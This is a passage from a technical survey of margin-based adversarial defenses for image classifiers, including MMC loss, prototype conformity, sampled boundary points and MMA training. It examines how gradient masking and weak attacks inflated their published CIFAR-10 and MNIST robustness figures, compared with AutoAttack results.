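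An extreme example uses one-pixel images, with one training image of class A at brightness 0.2 and one of class B at 0.8. The class centers in feature space are −10 for A and 10 for B. One feature map rises linearly from −10 at brightness 0.2 to 10 at 0.8. Another stays at −10 until 0.21, climbs to 10 by 0.23 and stays there.

| Feature map | MMC loss | L | r / L | Margin of A | Margin of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
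| Straight line | 0 | 33 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Steep ramp | 0 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

Both maps put the features exactly on their centers and have the same prototype conformity loss, −40 per image, so training does not favor either map. But on the steep ramp, image A is only 0.02 from the decision boundary. The ramp is also flat at both training images, so an attack that starts at either one has no gradient to follow.

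Real networks are closer to the ramp. Pang and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on their 32-layer network, and the average successful perturbation had an ℓ2 length of 0.17. If a typical image's features started near their class center, the perturbation moved them about 7.45, so g stretched the perturbation by a factor of about 44. L would have to be below 15 to guarantee robustness to perturbations of ℓ2 length 0.5, the usual budget on CIFAR-10.

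The ℓ2 lengths of the perturbations that fooled each network already gave reason to doubt the ℓ∞ results. The average was 0.07 for the cross-entropy network and 0.63 to 0.68 for adversarially trained ones. The MMC loss had apparently moved the boundary outward, but only to about a quarter of the distance that adversarial training achieved. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows ℓ2 lengths of up to 1.74, ten times the average perturbation that fooled the MMC network, so it would be surprising if the network still classified a quarter of the images correctly under attacks with that budget.

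Mustafa and colleagues state a condition for guaranteed robustness. If no perturbation within the budget can move an image's features by more than λ, and the features of different classes are more than 2λ apart, then the regions an attacker can reach do not overlap. But λ can be as large as L · ε, and training that widens the gap between classes may increase λ by the same factor, as in the scaling example above, where both grow tenfold. Mustafa and colleagues give no measured value of λ.

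Pang's *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, an undated talk that cites work from 2021, also omits the division by L. For the method that preceded the MMC loss, the talk measures robustness as r, half the smallest distance between two centers. Other networks do limit L, which makes it possible to prove robustness from a distance in feature space. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) applies this idea to classifiers with class prototypes.

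### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein tested two networks trained with the MMC loss and one trained with the prototype conformity loss, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Attack | MMC loss | MMC loss with adversarial training | Prototype conformity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 93.52 | 80.89 | 89.16 |
| Published attack | 31.4 | 55.0 | 32.32 |
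| APGD-CE | 89.48 | 57.07 | 8.16 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 0.00 | 43.50 | 1.13 |
| Targeted FAB | 0.00 | 44.06 | 0.71 |
| Square Attack | 35.82 | 49.73 | 33.91 |
| AutoAttack | 0.00 | 43.48 | 0.28 |

Without adversarial training, the MMC loss gave no robustness at this budget. With the prototype conformity loss, the network still classified about one image in 350 correctly under attack. That network was probably also trained without adversarial training, because the published 32.32% is close to Mustafa and colleagues' results for that version. If so, this test did not check their 46.7% for the adversarially trained version.

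The original evaluations of the two defenses failed for different reasons. Croce and Hein also ran plain PGD on the same networks, with 100 iterations, five restarts and three fixed step sizes. These are the accuracies it left:

| Network | Attack loss | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC loss | Cross-entropy | 85.72 | 85.73 | 85.67 |
| MMC loss | Carlini-Wagner | 1.88 | 0.54 | 1.42 |
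| Prototype conformity loss | Cross-entropy | 17.04 | 13.79 | 4.39 |
| Prototype conformity loss | Carlini-Wagner | 18.27 | 14.75 | 4.42 |

The success of an attack on the MMC network depends mainly on the attack's loss function and hardly at all on its step size. If the network's logits are the negative squared distances to the centers, an image whose features lie at the center of its true class has a logit of 0 for that class and −222 for every other class. A gap this wide makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish, but not that of the Carlini-Wagner loss.

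When attacking the prototype conformity network, the step size matters much more than the choice of loss. Mustafa and colleagues used ten steps of ε/10, which cover a total distance of ε. The allowed range for each pixel value is 2ε wide, so an attack that starts near one end cannot reach the other. They also tried attacking their own loss together with cross-entropy, but accuracy fell only from 27.2% to 27.09% because the attack was still too short and its steps were too small.

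Both groups had checked for gradient masking and found none. Mustafa and colleagues showed that iterative attacks were more effective than one-step attacks, that attacks with full access to the network were more effective than attacks made on a different network, and that accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. Pang and colleagues used SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone. Accuracy under SPSA fell from 57% to 37% as the number of samples per estimate rose from 128 to 8,192, but stayed above accuracy under PGD.

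Even a better gradient-free attack, Square Attack, would not have shown that the published figures were too high. It left accuracy at 35.82% and 33.91% on the two networks without adversarial training, both slightly above the published figures. A gradient-free attack that does worse than PGD proves little, because both attacks may have failed, as they did here.

### The adaptive attack on the MMC loss

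Tramèr and colleagues chose the MMC loss to represent the many defenses that replace cross-entropy in training. They expected cross-entropy to be a poor objective for attacking a network trained this way, and the logits supported this. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, which matches the geometry of the centers.

They had seen similar logits in an older defense, which they could break by dividing all the logits by a large constant. Doing the same here lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%, but this was still a bad sign because rescaling the logits should not help an attack on a robust network.

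Tramèr and colleagues then dropped cross-entropy and based their attack on the network's own classification rule, which is to choose the nearest center. For each wrong class, the attack minimizes the squared distance between the image's features and that class's center. This reduced accuracy to less than 0.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. They remark that an attacker can ignore most of the elaborate theory behind the defense.

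They also write that the original paper contained no analysis of adaptive attacks and relied on cross-entropy. This seems wrong. Pang and colleagues describe attack objectives written for their loss, and the 31.4% accuracy could hardly have come from cross-entropy, which leaves accuracy above 85% even with 100 iterations. The released code may have caused the misunderstanding. According to the project's code page, *Max-Mahalanobis Training*, running the adaptive attack requires editing a function in the attack library by hand to replace cross-entropy.

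The adaptive objective in the original PGD tests was also flawed, because it pushed features away from the true class's center but not toward any other center. With three classes, the centers form a triangle with sides of 17.3, so features have to move only 8.7 from their center to reach a boundary. If they instead move 20 directly outward, away from both other centers, the objective is much higher, but the network still classifies the input correctly.

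Pang and colleagues knew of a better objective, which subtracts the squared distance to the nearest wrong center. In their appendix, they call it the optimal choice for causing a misclassification, but they used it only in the Carlini-Wagner attack, which found the short ℓ2 perturbations. When the logits are negative squared distances, this objective is the same as the Carlini-Wagner loss in the table above, which reduced accuracy to as little as 0.54% when Croce and Hein used it in PGD. Croce and Hein's extra iterations probably don't explain the lower accuracy, since Pang and colleagues found about the same accuracy with 100 or 200 steps as with 50.

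They had even run PGD toward the center of a chosen wrong class, with the same objective that Tramèr and colleagues used apart from a factor of ½. Accuracy on the 32-layer network under this attack was 26.6%. They do not describe trying every wrong class in turn, which may account for much of the difference between the two results.

Their tables hint at a problem with the evaluation. At a budget of 16/255, the 32-layer network kept 13.4% accuracy under the targeted attack and 17.5% under the untargeted one. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, so it should never do worse than a targeted one. The adversarially trained cross-entropy networks show the expected order, for example 31.2% under the targeted attack and 16.0% under the untargeted one.

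Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the groups behind all thirteen defenses. All but one acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other, which the paper does not name, did not answer. It was probably not Pang's group, because Pang was the first author of three of the defenses and silence from that group would have counted as more than one case. The project's code page still describes the method as a way to train "more robust models without hurting clean accuracy". Pang's talk presents the MMC results under the heading of adaptive attacks and does not mention that the defense was broken, although it does say that the field's work on defenses had converged on adversarial training.

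### What the loss adds to adversarial training

The adversarially trained MMC network kept 43.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, so it is somewhat robust, but it is unclear how much of that robustness comes from the loss. In Pang and colleagues' own comparison, the same 32-layer architecture reached 55.0% with the MMC loss and 53.9% with cross-entropy, both after adversarial training. That advantage was only 1.1 points, and the MMC network's accuracy was 11.5 points lower under AutoAttack than in their comparison.

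Croce and Hein did not test the cross-entropy version, so the difference between it and the MMC network is unknown. Ordinary adversarially trained networks in their survey typically lost 3 to 5 points. A similar loss would lower the cross-entropy version from 53.9% to about 49% to 51%, still well ahead of the MMC network. That estimate may be too high, because 53.9% is a high starting figure for such a small network. A ResNet-18 from a 2020 paper on fast adversarial training had 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.34% clean accuracy. The MMC network matches its robustness but has 2.5 points less clean accuracy. This comparison gives little support to the new loss, although the two groups trained their networks differently.

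The adversarially trained MMC network also shows signs of gradient masking. Its accuracy was 49.73% under the gradient-free Square Attack, lower than the 57.07% under APGD-CE. Adversarial training with the MMC loss evidently did not remove the problem with cross-entropy attacks.

The most impressive published gain is the least believable. When Pang and colleagues trained against a targeted attack and tested with untargeted PGD at 16/255, the MMC network kept 45.1% accuracy and the cross-entropy network 16.0%. Doubling the perturbation budget from 8/255 had lowered the cross-entropy network's accuracy by 32 points and the MMC network's by only 8. Real margins could produce this pattern, but it is more likely that the attack stopped working against the MMC network.

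The Carlini-Wagner attack provides the best evidence for the MMC loss, because it used the suitable objective. For networks trained against an untargeted attack, the average ℓ2 perturbation was 0.73 with the MMC loss and 0.68 with cross-entropy. For those trained against a targeted attack, it was 0.85 and 0.63. These lengths are upper bounds from a single attack, so they are consistent with a modest gain in ℓ2 but don't establish one. The main claims for both defenses concern ℓ∞, where the results under strong attacks give no sign that separating the class centers improves adversarial training.

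## Pushing the boundary away through sampled boundary points

In *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019) found a point on the decision boundary for each training image, measured its distance from the image, and changed the weights to move the point farther away. By contrast, the linear margin estimate approximates the boundary's position from the slope at the image, and losses based on class centers don't locate the boundary at all.

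### A boundary point that moves with the weights

Write F(x; θ) for the logit margin at x when the network has weights θ. The boundary is the set of inputs where F = 0, also called the zero level set, hence the paper's title. To get there from a starting point p, Atzmon and colleagues repeat Newton's method:

next p = p − F(p; θ) · ∇F(p; θ) / ‖∇F(p; θ)‖₂²

Each step goes to the closest point on the linearized boundary, much as in DeepFool. Unlike DeepFool, which stops as soon as the class changes, this search continues until it reaches the boundary. In the earlier curved example, where the logit margin at distance δ is 1 − 0.1δ − 4δ², the steps lead to distances of 10, 5.0, 2.5, 1.3, 0.74, 0.53 and 0.49. The first is the linear margin estimate and the last is the true distance.

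Training also has to know how the point would move if the weights changed. Deep Defense gets this by backpropagating through every step of its attack. Atzmon and colleagues need only one extra layer, which computes

p(θ) = p − [ F(p; θ) − F(p; θ₀) ] · ∇F(p; θ₀) / ‖∇F(p; θ₀)‖₂²

Here θ₀ is the current weights, so p, F(p; θ₀) and the gradient are fixed, and only F(p; θ) changes with θ. At the current weights, the bracket is zero and p(θ) equals p. If an update raises the logit margin at p, the formula moves the point in the direction opposite the gradient, to where the logit margin returns to its old value.

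In the curved example, an update that adds 0.1 to the logit margin at the boundary point therefore moves the point out by 0.025, exactly as far as the boundary moves. If the update adds 0.1 only at the image, the point doesn't move, so the method avoids that weakness of the linear margin estimate.

The training loss for each image is a hinge on the distance to the sampled point:

loss = max( 0, ε − s · distance from x to p(θ) ),

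where s is 1 if the network classifies x correctly and −1 if it doesn't. With a target distance ε of 0.045, a correctly classified image whose sampled point is 0.02 away has a loss of 0.025, and training pushes the boundary outward until the distance reaches 0.045. A misclassified image at the same distance has a loss of 0.065, and training pulls the boundary toward it so that the image can end up on the right side.

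### The sampled point may not be the nearest

Xu and colleagues object that Atzmon's method doesn't directly increase the margin, because it increases the distance to a boundary point that is not the nearest one. The two-pixel example that showed DeepFool's weakness applies here too. Newton's method also ends at (−0.34, −0.32), a distance of 0.467, although the linearized boundary passes within 0.34 of the image. With a target of 0.4, the hinge is already zero, so it no longer pushes the boundary away, even though the image's margin is still below the target if the real boundary comes as close as the linearized one.

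For the robustness experiments, Atzmon and colleagues replaced Newton's method with the false-position method, which starts from two points on opposite sides of the boundary and homes in on a crossing between them. This method reliably finds a boundary point, but it searches only the line between the two starting points, and the nearest boundary point can easily lie off that line.

The formula for p(θ) works for any boundary point. At the nearest one, its gradient agrees with the one that Ding and colleagues derived. The objection therefore applies only to the search for boundary points. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, raised the related concern that a sparse set of samples might not control the whole boundary. With one point per image in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the boundary could move away from the image at the sampled point but stay where it was, or move closer,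 elsewhere.

### How large logits starve a cross-entropy attack

An early version of the paper claimed to beat the best earlier methods by 27% in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but nearly all of that gain came from the attack's arithmetic.

For two classes and a logit margin of m, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

−(1 − p_y) · ∇m, where 1 − p_y = 1 / (1 + eᵐ)

and p_y is the probability of the true class. With m = 5, the weight in front of ∇m is 1/149.4, or 0.0067. A weight this small does no harm, because PGD in ℓ∞ uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

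Multiplying all the logits by 40 leaves every prediction the same, but m becomes 200 and the weight falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single precision can't represent positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the weight as zero and PGD stays where it started.

The trouble starts well before that point. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that standard software calculates the weight on the true class's logit as p_y − 1, which becomes zero once m passes about 16.6 because p_y rounds to exactly 1. The software calculates the weight on the rival's logit separately, and that weight stays nonzero until m is about 88.

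| Logits multiplied by | Logit margin | Exact weight | Computed, true class | Computed, rival class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 40 | 200 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0 | 0 |

(The columns leave out the signs, which are opposite for the two classes.)

In the middle row the attack still moves, but possibly in the wrong direction. Suppose the true class's logit has gradient (4, 3) and the rival's has (1, −1), so the logit margin's gradient is (3, 4). The best ℓ∞ attack lowers both pixels, which reduces the logit margin by 7 for each unit of change in both pixels. Without the true class's term, the attack follows only the rival's gradient, so it raises the first pixel and lowers the second. The logit margin then falls by only 4 − 3 = 1 per unit. The corrected software by Barron and colleagues restores the missing term up to a margin of about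 88, but not at 200.

Atzmon's hinge loss doesn't penalize large logits. Multiplying them all by 40 doesn't move the boundary, so the sampled points can stay where they are and the loss is the same.

### Dividing the logits again

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on the CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets*. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss for 1,000 test images, first on the original network and then with its logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original network, the attack failed because almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the logits made the attack work without changing any predictions. The rival classes' weights must have been zero too for nearly all the entries to be zero, so the logit margins were probably above 88 on most images.

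In their full results, they also attacked the same network with cross-entropy using three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum, and then with APGD. All seven attacks left accuracy at exactly 78.94%, against 81.30% on clean images. This is another sign that the attacks weren't moving, since step size would then make no difference.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, automated the division. At every step, their attack rescales the logits according to the current gap between the two largest, so nobody has to guess a divisor. These are their results on the same network with 100 steps of PGD:

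| Attack loss | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.12 |
| Cross-entropy with rescaled logits | 40.12 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 40.07 |

Rescaling lowered this model's accuracy by 39 points, compared with 0.6 to 3.2 points for the other 14 CIFAR-10 models that Yu and colleagues attacked in ℓ∞. It therefore works as a test for this kind of masking and takes little compute, but it doesn't detect other kinds. Using a more recent attack isn't enough to reveal the masking, since GAMA-PGD, from 2020, left accuracy at 79.69%.

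Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found that language classifiers with badly scaled confidence also appear robust until the attacker rescales their logits. A similar logit-scaling attack had already shown that a defense that reweights training images by their estimated margin was less robust than it seemed.

### Which attack the authors used

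While revising *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, Atzmon and colleagues found that attacking the logit margin directly worked far better than attacking the cross-entropy loss. They added this attack to their evaluation, so the published version does not rely on the cross-entropy result. The attack uses the gradient of the logit margin, without a multiplying weight that could vanish. Under 20 steps of PGD, their CIFAR-10 network kept 79.74% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy and 43.17% when it used the logit margin.

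They blamed the weakness on large gradients at the boundary, which fits the arithmetic above. If the logit margin rises by 5,000 per unit of distance, it is 150 at a distance of 0.03, and the cross-entropy gradient is zero there.

Croce and Hein compared the published figures with those they obtained using AutoAttack. The adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues are a useful reference. The CIFAR-10 budget was 0.031 for Atzmon's network and 8/255 (about 0.0314) for Mądry's. The MNIST budget was 0.3 for both. All figures are accuracies in percent.

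| Attack | Sampled points, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Sampled points, MNIST | Adversarial training, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.30 | 87.14 | 99.35 | 98.53 |
| Published attack | 43.17 | 47.04 | 97.35 | 89.62 |
| APGD-CE | 79.67 | 44.75 | 99.10 | 90.57 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 41.16 | 44.28 | 94.16 | 90.57 |
| Targeted FAB | 40.73 | 44.75 | 95.26 | 93.69 |
| Square Attack | 47.99 | 53.10 | 90.86 | 88.56 |
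| AutoAttack | 40.22 | 44.04 | 90.85 | 88.50 |

On CIFAR-10, the published figure was only 3 points too high, about the same error as for Mądry's network. It was this close mainly because the attack used the right loss. The attack was also long enough, since its 20 steps of 0.003 cover 0.06, almost the full width of the allowed range (0.062). When Croce and Hein ran PGD on the same loss with 100 steps and five restarts, they measured robust accuracy between 40.2% and 42.3%.

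The MNIST figure was 6.5 points too high even though it came from the same loss. This was partly because the attack was short. Its 40 steps of 0.01 could move a pixel by at most 0.4, while the allowed range is 0.6 wide. But 100 steps with five restarts still left accuracy at about 94% to 96%, depending on the step size. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, lowered it to 90.86%, and the other three parts of AutoAttack together broke only one more image out of 10,000. So the gradients on MNIST were misleading in some way that changing the loss does not fix.

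Atzmon and colleagues' own appendix contained a warning sign of this. Their MNIST network was 97.78% accurate on adversarial examples made on a separate, adversarially trained network, but 99.23% accurate under a cross-entropy attack with full access to it. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. They wrote that attacks from other networks were generally less effective, but on MNIST this is true only for the attack on the logit margin.

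### What was left of the gain

On CIFAR-10, Atzmon's network showed no gain over adversarial training. Mądry's adversarially trained network has 3.8 points higher accuracy under AutoAttack and nearly 6 points higher clean accuracy. The comparison is a bit unfair because Mądry's network is a WideResNet-34-10, which is much larger than Atzmon's ResNet-18. However, the ResNet-18 from the 2020 paper on fast adversarial training also has higher robust and clean accuracy than Atzmon's.

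Atzmon's own comparison had already pointed the same way. It used one architecture throughout and included TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on original and perturbed images. These are the ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 under the logit-margin attack, in percent:

| Training method | Training budget or target distance | Clean | Under attack |
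|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.031 | 81.0 | 46.58 |
| Adversarial training | 0.045 | 74.97 | 48.02 |
| TRADES | 0.031 | 83.04 | 51.36 |
| TRADES | 0.045 | 79.52 | 51.22 |
| Sampled boundary points | 0.045 | 81.3 | 43.17 |

Atzmon and colleagues suspected batch normalization, which they had not adapted their method to handle. Batch normalization rescales a network's activations using statistics from the whole batch of images. Their suspicion is plausible, since Xu and colleagues removed batch normalization from their own study of boundary movement because it makes the boundary differ between training and testing.

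Results from a smaller convolutional network support this explanation. With sampled boundary points, it kept 38.45% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 38.54% under the logit-margin attack, so it showed no sign of oversized logits. The same architecture kept between 38.2% and 39.1% with adversarial training or TRADES, so the method did about as well as the standard defenses but no better. Croce and Hein tested only the ResNet-18, not this smaller network.

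On MNIST, some of the gain survived AutoAttack, which reduced the lead of Atzmon's network over Mądry's from the published 7.7 points to 2.35. It's hard to say how much of this lead comes from sampling the boundary. Atzmon and colleagues trained for a distance of 0.4, beyond the test budget of 0.3, and in their own tests that change alone raised adversarial training's score from 96.11% to 96.53%. The two networks also came from different groups, and when Atzmon and colleagues trained their own architecture adversarially, their method led by only about a point under their attack. The TRADES network in Croce and Hein's survey kept 92.81% under AutoAttack, 2 points more than Atzmon's, although TRADES had scored lower in Atzmon's evaluation.

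## Max-Margin Adversarial training

Max-Margin Adversarial training (MMA), by Ding and colleagues, searches for the shortest perturbation that causes each training image to be misclassified, then trains on the perturbed image. It thus aims to push the decision boundary away at the point nearest the image, whereas the point used by Atzmon and colleagues need not be the nearest. MMA resembles adversarial training in which each image has its own perturbation budget, and the budget changes as the network improves.

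### Lowering the loss at the boundary

MMA's objective has the same hinge shape as the Elsayed loss, but with the margin itself in place of the linear estimate:

Σ over correctly classified images of max( 0, d_max − d(x) ) + β · Σ over misclassified images of cross-entropy.

The threshold d_max is the target margin. If d_max is 12 levels, an image with a margin of 5 levels adds 7 to the objective, and one with a margin of 15 adds nothing. Misclassified images have no margin to enlarge, so they get ordinary training.

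To minimize this by gradient descent, training has to know how d(x) changes with the weights, even though d(x) is itself the outcome of a search. Write F for the logit margin and δ* for the shortest successful perturbation, so that F is zero at x + δ*. If an update raises F at that point by a small amount, the boundary moves outward until F has fallen back to zero:

change in d(x) = (change in F at x + δ*) / ‖∇F(x + δ*)‖q.

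The formula in this form comes from Xu and colleagues, who proved it for every ℓp norm, including ℓ∞. Ding and colleagues had derived a version for smooth losses and norms. Their printed formula lacks a minus sign, but their method changes the weights in the right direction. For ordinary ReLU networks, they proved only that some change to the weights lowers the loss at x + δ*, and that any such change enlarges the margin. Both results assume that the shortest perturbation is unique.

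MMA lowers the loss at x + δ* but treats the denominator as a constant, as Xu and colleagues point out. Suppose two images have slopes of 4 and 40 at their boundary points. Raising F by 0.1 moves the boundary by 0.025 for the first image and 0.0025 for the second. The true gradient of the mean margin would therefore give the first image ten times the weight of the second, but MMA weights them equally. Its update is useful for each image but doesn't quite follow the gradient of the mean margin, which MMA is meant to maximize.

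There is one more substitution. The highest rival logit can switch abruptly from one class to another, which made training unstable, so Ding and colleagues replaced it with a smooth combination of all the rivals:

soft logit margin = z_y − log Σ over j ≠ y of exp(z_j).

For logits of 3, 1 and 0.5, this gives 1.53 instead of 2. The soft version is never larger than the real logit margin, and with ten classes it is at most log 9 ≈ 2.2 smaller. It reaches zero where the true class has a probability of one half. The true class may still be far ahead of every other class there, for example if the other half is spread evenly over nine classes at 5.6% each. The soft boundary therefore lies closer to the image than the real one, so its distance from the image is a lower bound on the margin.

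The gradients of cross-entropy and the soft loss point in the same direction, so MMA minimizes cross-entropy at the perturbed image. Wherever the search succeeds, the true class has probability one half, so the factor between the two gradients is one half for each of these images.

### PGD, then bisection

To approximate δ*, MMA stores the margin it estimated for each training image on the previous pass through the data, and uses that margin as a PGD budget. On CIFAR-10, PGD takes ten steps. MMA then keeps the direction PGD found and adjusts only the perturbation's length, using ten rounds of bisection. If PGD fooled the network, the bisection searches between zero and the stored margin; otherwise, it searches longer lengths, up to 1.05 times d_max.

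Suppose d_max is 32 levels, the stored length is 6, and PGD at 6 levels fails to fool the model. The bisection then searches from 6 to 33.6 levels, and ten halvings narrow this range to less than 0.03 of a level. If the boundary lies at 7.5 levels in the direction PGD found, MMA trains on the image perturbed by that amount and uses 7.5 as the next PGD budget.

Bisection finds the distance to the boundary along the direction PGD chose, but it can't correct that direction. If the boundary is only 5 levels away in some other direction, MMA pushes it back at 7.5 and may leave the closer part where it is. Xu and colleagues raised the same objection to Atzmon's method, although a direction chosen by PGD should usually come much closer to the nearest point. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the search isn't guaranteed to find the optimum, and suggest that another minimum-norm attack, such as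 DDN, could replace it.

A failed search probably does more harm in MMA than a failed attack does in ordinary adversarial training, which uses the perturbed image whether or not the network misclassifies it. If MMA finds no misclassified point within d_max along the chosen direction, it treats the image as safe, and the hinge drops the perturbed version from the loss. A network whose gradients cause PGD to fail would therefore get less training for robustness on the images where PGD fails.

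### A loss surface too flat for PGD

Something like this happened in the early experiments. Ding and colleagues took perturbations of 8 levels that had failed to fool a network trained only on the MMA loss, and plotted the logit margin along the line from each image to its perturbed version. The curves were much flatter than for an adversarially trained network, which left PGD little slope to follow. Their remedy was to add ordinary cross-entropy on the unperturbed images:

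loss = ⅓ · cross-entropy on clean images + ⅔ · MMA loss.

The extra term raises the logit margin at the image, so the function has to fall more steeply between the image and the decision boundary. The weights were chosen after trying three pairs.

They checked the effect by adding attacks transferred from other networks. If PGD works well on a network, transferred attacks should add almost nothing. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent:

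| Training | PGD on the network itself | Transferred attacks added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA loss alone, d_max = 32 levels | 53.70 | 46.31 | 7.39 |
| MMA with the clean loss, d_max = 32 levels | 50.20 | 47.18 | 3.02 |
| Adversarial training, ε = 8 levels | 46.49 | 46.47 | 0.02 |

Adding a loss on clean images lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 86.11% to 84.36%, but raised its average robust accuracy over eight budgets from 21.14% to 22.51%. Ding and colleagues attribute both changes to the steeper loss surface, which strengthens the attacks used in training and so shifts the emphasis toward robustness.

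The clean loss reduced the problem but did not remove it. The three-point gap is large compared with 0.02, and it grows with the budget. At 20 levels, PGD alone left 22.57% accuracy, and the transferred attacks reduced it to 10.16%. It is a standard symptom of gradient masking when transferred attacks succeed where direct ones fail. Ding and colleagues thought masking unlikely, mainly because a gradient-free attack had found nothing new.

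### What a fixed budget does to a margin

MMA's main theoretical argument against ordinary adversarial training concerns its fixed ε. Take the loss to be −F, the negative of the logit margin, and let ρ be the highest loss anywhere within ε of the image. Now suppose a training update lowers that highest loss. Ding and colleagues proved that the distance at which the loss first reaches the old value ρ cannot shrink. How useful this is depends on where ε lies relative to the margin d:

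- If ε = d, then ρ = 0. The distance in question is the margin itself, so the margin cannot shrink.
- If ε < d, the loss reaches ρ on the near side of the boundary, so training raises a lower bound on the margin.
- If ε > d, the loss reaches ρ on the far side, so training raises only an upper bound.

Suppose F = 5 − δ along the only direction that matters, with δ in levels. The margin is 5. If ε is 8, the worst value of F within the budget is −3. Updating the function to F = 2 − δ/2 improves this to −2, and F now reaches −3 at a distance of 10 instead of 8. The network has improved by the standard of adversarial training, but the margin has fallen from 5 to 4.

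A smaller ε guarantees only a lower bound on the margin. With ε at 3, the worst value of F is 2. If an update moves the point where F falls to 2 from a distance of 3 to 3.5, the margin must be more than 3.5, but it could still be smaller than the original 5.

The theorem suggests starting with a small budget ε and raising it gradually so that it does not exceed the margins. Ding and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, raising ε from zero over 50 passes through the data. With a fixed budget of 24 levels, the network's clean accuracy was 10.9%, close to chance. With a gradual increase to 24 levels, it reached 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% accuracy against attacks of 8 levels. When the final budget was 8 levels, raising ε gradually made almost no difference. These results fit the theorem, although starting with an easier task might also help for other reasons.

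Ding and colleagues also measured the ℓ2 margins of 500 training images after each training pass, using a 1,000-step DDN attack. By the end of training, 20.4% of the images had margins below 0.05 under MMA, compared with 37.8% under adversarial training. They concluded that adversarial training "gives up" on hard images.

This comparison is less favorable to MMA than it appears. The adversarially trained network was trained with a budget of 2.5, five times the usual ℓ2 value, and misclassified 34.8% of clean test images. The MMA network, with d_max at 3.0, misclassified 17.9%. A misclassified image has a margin of zero, so most of the images with margins below 0.05 may have been misclassified. MMA shows no such advantage when the networks have similar clean accuracy. Under a Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 test images, a quarter of the margins were below 0.26 for an MMA network with 84.2%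 clean accuracy, and below 0.30 for an adversarially trained one with 83.8%. Training with an excessive budget does seem to sacrifice hard images, as the theorem would predict, but training with a moderate budget did not do so here.

### From the original tests to AutoAttack

The evaluation was thorough by the standards of 2018. Ding and colleagues ran PGD ten times on each CIFAR-10 network, with 100 steps per run, using cross-entropy for half of the runs and the Carlini-Wagner loss for the other half. They also tested each network against the attacks made on all the other networks in the comparison. This brought the total to 320 attacks per image in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, and 900 on MNIST. They counted an image as broken if any of these attacks succeeded.

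Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on three of the MMA networks. The table compares them with networks trained by other groups. Rony and colleagues designed the DDN attack and trained the DDN network on its perturbations. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Setting | Training | Clean | Published, under attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | MMA | 84.36 | 47.18 | 41.44 |
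| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Adversarial training (Mądry) | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | MMA | 88.02 | 66.18 | 66.09 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | DDN | 89.05 | 67.6 | 66.44 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | MMA | 98.95 | 92.59 | 91.40 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | Adversarial training (Mądry) | 98.53 | 89.62 | 88.50 |

On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, MMA was 0.14 points ahead of Mądry's network in the published figures but 2.6 points behind under AutoAttack. The reversal is larger than this because the published figures come from different attacks. When Ding and colleagues ran their own attacks on Mądry's network, its accuracy fell to 44.68%, which gave MMA a lead of 2.5 points under the same attacks. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Mądry's network by only another 0.6 points but lowered MMA's by 5.7.

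Mądry's network is also larger than MMA's WideResNet-28-4. But an adversarially trained network of the same size as MMA's had 46.47% accuracy under Ding's attacks. Croce and Hein did not test that network, but if AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by about as much as it lowered Mądry's, it would still have nearly 46%, more than four points above MMA.

MMA kept a 2.9-point lead on MNIST, but the lead doesn't seem to come from choosing a separate budget for each image. The MMA network had trained with a d_max of 0.45, well above the test budget of 0.3. In the original tests, an adversarially trained network whose budget rose gradually to 0.45 did slightly better than MMA (93.29% against 92.59%). Ding and colleagues themselves concluded that MMA brought no extra benefit on MNIST.

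The gradient-free attack was SPSA, which Pang and colleagues had also relied on. Ding and colleagues ran it on the first 100 test images and found no adversarial example that PGD had missed. Over the whole CIFAR-10 test set, however, AutoAttack left accuracy 5.7 points lower than the combined PGD and transferred attacks did, and 8.8 points lower than PGD alone. At that rate, one would expect PGD to have missed adversarial examples for roughly six to nine of the 100 images.

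### Why choosing a target helped

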